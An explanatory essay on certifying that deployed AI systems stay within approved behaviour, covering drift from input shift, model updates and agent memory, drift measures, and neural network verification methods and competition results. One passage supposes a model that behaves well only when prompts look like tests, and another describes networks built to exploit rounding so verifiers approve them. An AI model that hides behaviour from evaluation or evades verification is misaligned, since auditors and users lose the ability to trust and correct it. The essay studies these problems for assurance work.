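# Can mathematical stability bounds certify that a deployed AI system still behaves as approved?

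## The claim and the terms it needs

In an AI audit, someone other than the system's maker measures what the system does against a standard. The auditor usually tests the system before release and then approves or refuses it. An approved system may run for months or years, during which users bring new kinds of requests, the developer adjusts or replaces the model, and the system may store notes from earlier work that influence what it does next. The test results describe the system as it was on the day of the audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives this as a reason to continue audits during deployment, since testing beforehand cannot fully anticipate how a system will behave among real users.

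Some researchers hope that stability bounds can offer more than repeated testing. A *stability bound* is a proved inequality that limits how far a system's behaviour can change when its inputs, its weights (the learned numbers inside a model) or its running time change by a given amount. Engineers use such inequalities to show that an aircraft or a power grid stays near a safe state after a disturbance. If an auditor could prove one for an AI system, approval of the tested system would also cover the system that people use later.

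The *deployed system* is the model together with its prompts, tools, memory, filters and serving software, as users encounter it. The *approved behaviour* is what the auditor accepted, either the behaviour of a fixed reference version or a written *specification*. A specification is a condition on inputs and outputs that is precise enough to prove or refute. *Drift* is any departure of the deployed system from the approved behaviour, whatever the cause, and a *drift measure* is a number for its size. A *certificate* consists of a stability bound, the assumptions under which it holds and the version of the system it applies to.

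### The claim and its proponents

In its strongest form, the claim is that an auditor can prove, before deployment, that a system's behaviour will stay within a set distance of what the auditor approved. The auditor chooses a way to measure drift and a limit on it, states which inputs, updates and stored memories the system may meet, and proves from the model's mathematics that no combination of them can move behaviour past the limit. After release, somebody still has to check that the inputs, updates and memories stay within the stated range, but nobody has to test the behaviour again.

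The most direct recent argument for such a requirement comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that designs feedback for machines. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) treat a generative model as a dynamical system, one whose state changes step by step under a rule. They point out that a benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed test set, which developers can overfit or game, while a certificate lists the conditions under which it can fail. They propose extending guarantees from a single feature or layer to a full system, and requiring them before deployment rather than using them for audits afterwards.

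This is a programme for future work, though Amo Alonso and Pavone already have two guarantees. The first is a condition on the connections between layers that keeps a model's internal representations of different words from quickly becoming indistinguishable. The second comes from a sampling procedure that estimates which outputs a series of prompts can bring about. By its estimate, five turns of feedback could reach barely half of the output range of Gemma3-4B, a small open model that had to vary the formality of its writing. Neither result limits how far a system can move from its approved behaviour. Amo Alonso and Pavone also describe such certificates as independent of any particular prompt distribution. That seems to overstate what the sampling procedure offers, because its guarantee for many opening contexts depends on a chosen distribution of those contexts, and users may start to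 open their conversations differently.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, approach certificates through regulation. They compare the rules of the European Union, China and the United States and find that no major framework states "acceptable risk" as a number or supplies a technical method for checking it. Aviation does set such numbers, for example by requiring that a flight-control function fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then show by statistical sampling that the system fails no more often than that.

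An auditor of drift can use the public threshold, but the certificate covers a failure rate within a fixed range of inputs and does not bound drift. Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever the developer materially updates the system or its field of use changes. They also write that the certified rate no longer holds if the real environment moves materially away from the tested one.

Others share the ambition but acknowledge that it is still far off. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) envisages quantitative risk bounds like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. In 2024 the British research agency ARIA set out to show that frontier AI could work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees. It aimed thereby to build agreement that powerful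 AI should be deployed only through verifying "gatekeepers". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now focuses on tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware and control systems.

### Three sources of drift

A system's behaviour can differ from what an auditor approved even if nobody changes the model. One cause is *distribution shift*, where the inputs met in use differ from those on which the system was assessed. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, studies a frozen model under gradual shift, with an array of gas sensors as the main example. The array produces 128 numbers per measurement, and these readings shift over ten successive batches of data while the classifier keeps applying the same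 rule.

The model or its software can also change. Many organisations rent a model from a provider and reach it only through a name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models act as venture investors, judging startup pitches and deciding how much to invest, and varied only the founders' gender, origin and university. Four models were audited in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under its old name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of the earlier amount. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, whereas New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a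 hiring tool for up to a year.

Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider serves the same model with different infrastructure, filters or default settings, from *product drift*, in which the name comes to refer to a different model or to none. The response does not reveal the change in either case, so a certificate has to identify the version it covers. Ammann observes that a party that did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question.

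Deliberate updates change decisions outside the area their developers intend. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) had the developer of each update declare beforehand which inputs it should affect, then counted the decisions that changed elsewhere, mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. When updates for a subject area or a new policy were made with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. They also ran an unchanged model on differently grouped batches of requests, which slightly alters its low-precision arithmetic. This alone changed the substance of 11 to 21% of responses in open-ended chat. An auditor who counts every such change as drift would therefore find considerable drift in an unmodified system.

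The remaining source is context or memory that accumulates while the weights stay fixed. Some agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, save short lessons from completed work and retrieve the relevant ones later. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather such lessons from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. On a set of harmful web tasks, the attack success rate rose from 37 to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. It rose for all seven models tested, on all three benchmarks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

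To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. In that comparison, which used a memory that grew during deployment, GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions, so the difference came from the content of the memories. Case by case, most of the failures came from lessons that taught the agent how to complete tasks but not when to refuse.

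Memory can also carry irrelevant preferences into later work. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories degraded the tool calls of every model tested, even when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories was biased. Neutral memories had little effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports abrupt declines in safety after specific incidents in an agent's experience, so the change need not be gradual. It is much less clear how fast memory-driven drift proceeds in real businesses. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but all the paper's figures come from simulated workflows.

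Memory could formally be treated as a changed input, because the model receives retrieved memories along with the user's request. It differs from other changed inputs because the system helps write it. An odd action can leave a memory that makes even odder actions more likely later. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe this process as a loop in which the next context depends on the present context, the model's action and any outside intervention. They don't model the rule that combines these, because it involves the external world.

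### The common form of a bound

Every stability bound has the same outline:

drift ≤ sensitivity × size of change

Suppose a model turns a sensor reading into a risk score, and a proof shows that the score never moves by more than 0.02 when the reading moves by one unit. If the sensor drifts by at most ten units a month, the score for the same physical situation can move by at most 0.2 a month. Here 0.02 is a *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of output change to input change that a function allows. A change to the model might be measured by the distance between the old and new weights, and a change to memory by the amount of stored text, though we wouldn't expect harm to grow in proportion to the amount of text.

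Landers gives a fuller instance. Let r(t) be the model's expected loss at time t (its average penalty for errors), T the length of the deployment, and Xₜ the input at time t, moving with velocity Ẋₜ. The Jacobian J lists how steeply the model's score rises or falls with each component of the input, so the product JẊₜ is the speed at which the score moves. A constant β converts movement of the score into movement of the loss. The result is

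variance of r over the deployment ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(Xₜ)Ẋₜ‖² dt

The proof first uses Wirtinger's inequality, which shows that a quantity that changes slowly cannot fluctuate much over a fixed period. It then uses the chain rule to limit the loss's rate of change to β times the speed of the score. Because sensitivity and movement are multiplied, rapid movement does no harm in a direction where the model is flat, but even slow movement can add up if the direction is steep.

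The bound assumes that the inputs move continuously, that the model stays frozen, and that the loss changes only as fast as the score allows along the path the inputs actually take. Landers stresses that this last condition does not follow from a shift in inputs alone. If the right answers also vary along the path, the bound gains an extra term that making the model smoother does not generally reduce.

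The inequality also limits how much the loss fluctuates around its own average, whereas an auditor wants its distance from the value on the day of approval. The same ingredients supply that through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|r(t) − r(0)| ≤ β √( t ∫₀ᵗ E‖J(Xₛ)Ẋₛ‖² ds )

If β is 1 and the root-mean-square speed of the score stays below 0.01 a month, the expected loss can change by at most 0.06 over six months. But the integral covers the score's movement after the auditor signs, which has not happened yet.

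The general form contains three unknowns. The *drift measure* has to be chosen, and a poor choice yields a theorem that is true but irrelevant. The *sensitivity* is a property of the system, which an auditor has to calculate or bound from above. If the only provable value is very large, the result is a *vacuous bound*, which is true but too loose to exclude anything of interest. The *size of change that deployment will bring* has to be forecast, because analysing the model cannot determine how its users will behave. A developer can promise to keep updates within a limit, but an organisation that rents its model cannot make that promise on the provider's behalf. A certificate can therefore guarantee only that behaviour will stay within a given distance of what was approved if the change stays below a given size, and someone has to measure that change during deployment.

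When the inputs and the model both change, an auditor can bound the total drift by adding two terms, provided the drift measure obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route). The first term covers the change from the old model to the new one on the old inputs. The second covers the change from the old inputs to the new ones under the new model, so it depends on the new model's sensitivity. A Lipschitz constant proved for the approved weights can't be used for this second term, because the weights have changed.

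The same rule explains why the reference version has to stay fixed. If each monthly update may differ from its predecessor by one percentage point, the twelfth may differ from the approved model by twelve. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns that a series of individually tolerated declines can end far below the original model, and suggests comparing every release with a fixed reference or keeping a budget for the total decline. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses a budget and combines audit records across successive updates into one lifetime guarantee. Rath instead uses each workflow's first 20 interactions as the baseline. This shows whether an agent has changed since the workflow began, but an agent that was already far from its approved behaviour at the start would look stable.

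### Average and worst-case measures

Many drift measures compare two probability distributions: how often the approved system takes each action, P, and how often the present system does, Q. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any one event, where an event may be a single action or any set of actions. It equals half the sum of the differences over all actions:

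TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂(Q(a)/M(a))

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two systems acts, and an observer sees only the action. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that the observer gains about the coin. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, but the divergence itself does not, so a chain of twelve updates with a divergence of 0.0001 each can add up to 0.0144, which is 144 times the single step.

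Suppose that an action that never occurred in the audit, such as transferring a customer's savings to an unknown account, now occurs once in 10,000 decisions, while all other actions keep their relative frequencies. The total variation distance is 0.0001. The new action contributes ½ × 0.0001 × log₂ 2 = 0.00005 bits to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and all the other actions together add about two billionths of a bit. Both measures range from 0 to 1, so both values are very close to the minimum. But a system that makes a million decisions a month would carry out about a hundred such transfers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would be nearly the same if a harmless action instead rose from 50% to 50.8% of decisions.

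Total variation distance gives some protection here because it limits how much the probability of any event can change. If it stays below 0.01, no action can become more frequent by more than one in a hundred decisions. But to keep a catastrophic action below one in ten million, the auditor would have to prove a limit of about 0.0000001. The expected harm per decision can grow by as much as the total variation distance times the worst possible harm, so a small distance is reassuring only where the worst harm is modest.

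Measures that use ratios of probabilities react more strongly. The largest ratio of present to approved probability is infinite if the approved probability was truly zero, but an audit cannot establish that it was. If the approved system would have made the transfer once in 100 million decisions, the ratio is 10,000, which is still large enough to notice. Kullback–Leibler divergence hides the change again because it averages the logarithm of the ratio over the present system's decisions, and this action adds only about 0.0013 bits to that average.

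A worst-case measure takes the largest change over all permitted inputs or actions, however rarely they occur. A specification that forbids the transfer is worst-case, since a single occurrence violates it. Proofs over a whole region of inputs are meant to give worst-case guarantees. These guarantees are harder to obtain, and one odd input that no user would ever send can make the measure large.

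*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also proves a limit on average drift under an assumed random process. It combines two measures in one score for agents: the weighted share of rules that the agent is breaking at a given step, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's recent actions and a reference distribution from a validated calibration session. The divergence gives early warning of changes in behavior that have not yet broken a rule, but it detects rare actions poorly. If an action happens once in 10,000 decisions, about nine in ten records of 1,000 actions will not include it. Averaging also weakens the rule-breaking measure, since breaking one of twenty equally weighted rules raises it by only 0.05. Bhardwaj therefore keeps a separate class of hard rules, and a single violation of any of them breaches the contract whatever the score.

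Averages can hide common changes as well as rare ones. A lender may approve 40% of applicants both before and after an update but approve different people, leaving the overall distribution of its decisions unchanged. Comparing the two systems on the same inputs reveals the difference, and the share of decisions that change is always at least the total variation distance between the two overall distributions. Usama and Qadir found a case of this in a medical update to a Qwen model. Accuracy on questions outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 9.9% of the answers changed, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong.

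### Behaviour that was already bad

A drift bound compares a system with its reference, which may itself be flawed. In Facchini's study, founders from elite universities received more investment in all 16 runs of the models, including those of the first audit. If a certificate of zero drift had existed in September 2025, it would have guaranteed that this bias continued unchanged, and the later fall to four fifths would have counted against the system. Usama and Qadir say the same of their own certificates, which count beneficial changes outside the declared area as leakage and show where an update acted but not whether its effects were good.

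The auditor also cannot rely on tests alone to clear the reference first. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for demographic bias or narrow capabilities, but object to relying on them for claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective.

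Suppose a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test. Its weights never change, so comparing it with the reference version input by input shows zero drift throughout the deployment. A bound on sensitivity to inputs could in principle expose the problem, by requiring that small differences between test prompts and real prompts have little effect on the model's action. Nobody could prove a tight bound for this model, because its behaviour changes sharply at the boundary between test prompts and real ones. But a failed proof would not show that the model was hiding something, since a proof can also fail because the method is too weak.

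*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) instead defines drift as distance from what the system's owner wants, so behaviour that was bad from the first day counts as drift. If two runs with the same internal record can differ in whether they meet the owner's goal, a monitor that uses only that record cannot completely certify the absence of drift. It also needs labels from outside that link the record to results.

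A written specification is the more practical remedy, though it covers only the behavior it describes. If the specification had required that founders who differ only in their university receive the same amount, the investment models would have failed the first audit, before any question of drift arose.

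## Proving what a network does for every input in a region

*Neural network verification* is the field that uses a network's weights to try to prove that the network meets a specification for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested.

A verification problem consists of a network f with fixed weights, a region X of permitted inputs and a condition ψ on the outputs. For an image classifier, X might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps in each colour value, and ψ might require "stop sign" to keep the highest score. Researchers call this property *local robustness*. The verifier, which is a program, has to settle whether

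ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

The verifier searches for a *counterexample*, an input in X whose output violates ψ. A single counterexample refutes the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. Sometimes it runs out of time before it can do either.

Many verifiers try quick attacks before attempting a proof. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) did this in *Veriphi* for a classifier of handwritten digits. The attacks found counterexamples for 40% of the images, and the average time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can take five levels, the region contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures, which is too many to check one by one, so a proof has to treat the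 region as a whole.

A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property of the kind it handles.

### Interval bounds

The simplest sound method is interval propagation. A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one in this field is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the inputs x to a layer y = Wx + b lie between lower limits lₓ and upper limits uₓ. Then the outputs lie between

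l_y = W⁺lₓ + W⁻uₓ + b

u_y = W⁺uₓ + W⁻lₓ + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight contributes least when its input is smallest, and a negative weight when its input is largest. A ReLU then turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has a range that contains every possible output.

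That range can be much too wide, because intervals discard the connections between values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

Both y₁ and y₂ range over [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] for z. But x₂ cancels, leaving z = 2x₁, so the true range is [−2, 2]. For z to reach 4, x₂ would have to be both 1 and −1 at once.

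The error compounds with depth. If a network repeats this sum and difference in every layer, the true range doubles every two layers while the interval quadruples. After 20 layers, the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps track of these connections. It encloses each nonlinear unit between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input x lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the lines are

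λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and the lower line passes through the origin. If the range does not cross zero, the ReLU is a straight line there and needs no approximation.

The method then works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each unit that enters with a positive weight by its upper line and each unit that enters with a negative weight by its lower line, then does the same for the layer before. At the input it arrives at a single linear function a·x + c that is never below the true output. If each input can move by at most ε from a starting point x₀, the largest value of this function is

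a·x₀ + c + ε Σ|aᵢ|

In the example above, working backwards gives z = 2x₁ and therefore the exact range. With ReLUs, the bounds are still somewhat loose. Let w = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), with y₁ and y₂ as before. The true range of w is [0, 2], and intervals give [0, 4]. The upper lines for the two ReLUs are y₁/2 + 1 and y₂/2 + 1, so w ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. With λ = 0 the lower bound is 0, so the linear method gives [0, 3].

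Every slope λ between 0 and 1 yields a valid bound, but a poor choice makes the bound looser. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts each unit's slope by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

The lines for each unit depend on its limits l and u, which the verifier has to compute first. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments show how much these intermediate limits can affect the final bounds. They split classifiers of handwritten digits between two graphics processors (GPUs) and, to reduce communication between them, computed some intermediate limits with intervals instead of linear bounds. Each pixel could change by up to 0.02. On a network from an earlier verification competition with two layers of 256 units, the final bounds matched those of the full linear method to within a ten-millionth. With four layers, the upper bound was looser by 4.0 and the lower bound by 5.6, and on another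 four-layer network the bounds were looser by about 2.5. With six layers, the upper bound was looser by 750 and the lower bound by 792. A digit classifier's scores typically lie within a few dozen points of each other, so the six-layer bounds were valid but too loose to be useful.

### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can pick a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative and check the two cases separately. The property holds if it holds in both cases. The ReLU's output equals its input in the positive case and is zero in the negative case, so the verifier no longer has to approximate that unit.

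Suppose the specification for the last example requires w ≤ 2.5. The linear bound of 3 does not prove this, so the verifier splits on y₁:

- If y₁ is negative, its ReLU gives zero and w is at most y₂/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2. This case is finished.
- If y₁ is zero or more, w is at most y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits again, on y₂.
 - If y₂ is zero or more, w = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
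 - If y₂ is negative, w = y₁, which is at most 2.

All three finished cases stay below 2.5, which proves the property.

This procedure is *branch-and-bound*. It is sound and, for ReLU networks, complete, because once the verifier has split every unit, each case is a linear problem that standard algorithms solve exactly. Interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but not complete. They can fail to prove a true property, so a failure does not show whether a counterexample exists. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines tuned linear bounds with branch-and-bound and processes thousands of cases at once on a GPU. For networks with few inputs, verifiers often divide the input region instead of the ReLUs.

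### What worst-case hardness means

The number of cases can double with every ReLU. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

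The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each clause contains three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to find values that make every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if all are false. The negation of q is 1 − q. A last unit adds up the clause values, so a network for n clauses can output n only if the puzzle has a solution.

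The inputs also have to be 0 or 1, but an input region allows every value in between. The construction that Katz and colleagues published for this step also allows intermediate values such as 0.5, but this is easy to fix and the theorem still holds. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the specification can require it to be zero.

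So no complete verifier can be fast on every ReLU network, unless all the problems in this family turn out to be easy. An auditor therefore can't promise in advance that a proof attempt will finish. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The networks that Katz and colleagues studied had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. But in tests of ten specifications, the splits were always nested well below 300 levels deep, and after the program had split about a tenth of the units, bounds often determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive. The theorem also doesn't limit methods that are sound but incomplete, since these may stop without an answer.

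### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on current verifiers comes from an annual competition that has run since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, in 24 groups. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The average time limit ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the group. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing for leaving a problem open. Each tool ran on one rented cloud machine, with either 64 virtual processors and no GPU or a single GPU with 16 or 24 GB of memory.

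The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Nearly a third of all problems came from one group of tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and it settled all of them. Without that group, it settled 91%. Its results varied widely between groups, as the selection below shows.

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
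| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network, and the winning tool proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. The vision transformers had less than a thousandth as many weights, but 77 of their 200 properties remained unresolved. Another group contained 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, using constructions like those in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. Four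 tools solved all 100, so even these networks are manageable at that size. A further group contained existing networks rewritten to compute the same functions in a form that is harder to verify. A proof may therefore fail because of how a network is written rather than how it behaves.

These shares do not estimate how often an ordinary network would pass, because the proposers of several groups had removed the easiest problems, and some had removed most properties with known counterexamples. Many of the regions are also very small. One group concerns indoor cameras that make movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The winner settled 99 of the group's 100 problems, but a camera on a moving robot would shake far more.

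Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One group used classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2 of 255 steps, one network classified 84% of the unchanged test pictures correctly, and for 66% it was proved to classify correctly under every allowed change. At 8 steps, the figures for a network of the same design fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% on unchanged pictures. Even for networks trained to be verifiable, about 3,000 of 60,000 proof attempts were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

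The competition also shows why an auditor shouldn't accept a property as proved just because a verifier reports it. The organisers check counterexamples by running the network, but they have no such check for proofs. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. The people who proposed this group of problems had filtered out properties with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other groups, and α,β-CROWN received one, on a set of problems designed with hidden counterexamples.

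The runner-up, Vibecheck, incurred none. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it settled 3,108 problems. Independent checking is more important now that people can write such tools this quickly. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs as well as verdicts. A separate, simpler program could then check the proofs.

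### Memory limits

Verifying a network takes much more memory than running it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed linear bounds for a network whose main layer has 4,096 inputs, 262,144 units and about 4 GB of weights. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, this took 26.8 GB on one GPU, more than any machine in the competition had. Dividing both the weights and the bound calculations between two GPUs halved the peak memory on each, but loosened the bounds on deeper networks. Dividing only the stored weights reproduced the single-GPU bounds bit for bit, but saved just 34 to 39% of peak memory on wide networks.

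During branch-and-bound, the verifier has to store adjustable slopes for every unit in every open case, and these soon take up more memory than the weights. A six-layer digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights needed about 1.5 GB, so dividing the weights between GPUs did not reduce memory use. A small vision transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed about 1 GB.

Deshmukh and colleagues report a larger success, on a logistics model with 105.8 million weights that plans cargo for Airbus transport aircraft. Their verifier proved 4 of 10 robustness properties and refuted the other 6, taking an average of 2.6 seconds per property. There are reasons to doubt these figures. The stated peak memory of 380 MB is less than the weights alone would occupy in the usual 32-bit format. In the same paper, the share of digit images with a proof rises from 18% to 78% for one network as the region grows, even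 though a proof for a larger region also covers every smaller region inside it.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Local robustness is easy to state but rarely expresses what an owner wants from a system. The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have specifications with a plain physical meaning. The developers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Because they were concerned about the table's memory needs on certified aircraft hardware, they explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB.

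Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle towards it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies. Each network outputs a score for five kinds of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because a fault can lie between the tested points.

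They used their verifier, Reluplex, to check ten specifications. One forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, under stated limits on distance and speed. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it was applied to, in about eight hours total. It also proved a specification that requires a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A third specification limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and four more attempts ran out of time. In the 2026 competition, which applied the first four specifications to all 45 networks, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

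Reluplex also produced useful refutations. For one specification, it found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, which served as the approved behaviour, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For another, it found counterexamples in 35 networks, which the developers judged acceptable. The specification had not allowed for the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A refuted property may therefore mean that the specification needs correcting.

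The proofs concern single pieces of advice from prototype networks. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because avoiding one also depends on the aircraft's sensors, its movement and the other pilot. Katz and colleagues leave a proof that covers all of these together to future work.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order of operations can therefore change a network's output, and that order may differ between processors, software libraries and batch sizes. Usama and Qadir's experiment with regrouped requests showed the same effect in language models.

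For an ordinary network the resulting errors are usually tiny, and a proof with a comfortable margin will normally still hold. The risk is greater when the developer has something to hide. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how an attacker can construct images that fool a verified network, and how changes to a network's design or weights can make CROWN give wrong results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. An auditor could verify such a network on one machine and approve it, even though it behaves differently on users' machines.

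These attacks can work even when the verifier's mathematics is correct. Szász and colleagues point out that a method can correctly bound a network's exact output without bounding the rounded output that users receive. Bounding the rounded output takes much more computation, particularly if the order of operations can vary from run to run. The 2020 paper suggests modelling the rounding of both the verifier and the deployed software, or using quantised networks that avoid floating-point numbers. Some verifiers partly guard against rounding errors. PyRAT, third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Reluplex limits the accumulated error in its own calculations, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

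The competition also had to decide when a counterexample counts. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the requirements only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property and another could still receive credit for refuting it. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the region. The organisers ran it in a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor, and it counted against another tool's proof only if the output violated the property without any tolerance. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool kept its points but the result did not override a proof. This makes the scoring reproducible, but as Ladner and colleagues say, it cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation. A certificate for a deployed system would therefore have to name the software and hardware along with the weights.

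### Inputs inside and outside the region

Subject to these reservations, a proof protects against one source of drift. If the weights stay fixed, distribution shift within the region cannot cause a violation, because the proof covers every input there, regardless of how often it occurs. If the proof also shows that a score stays between l and u, the score cannot differ by more than u − l between any two inputs in the region. If the weights change, the guarantee no longer applies unless another proof covers the new weights.

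How useful such a proof is depends on the region. For ACAS Xu, the region is a range of distances, angles and speeds, so a simple monitor can compare each new input with the limits and raise an alarm when one falls outside. For local robustness, it is a tiny neighbourhood around one test picture. A new photograph will almost certainly differ from every test picture by more than 2 brightness steps in at least one pixel, so none of the proofs will apply to it. Proofs around 200 test pictures give an auditor useful evidence of how sensitive the network is near those pictures, but they do not certify its later behaviour.

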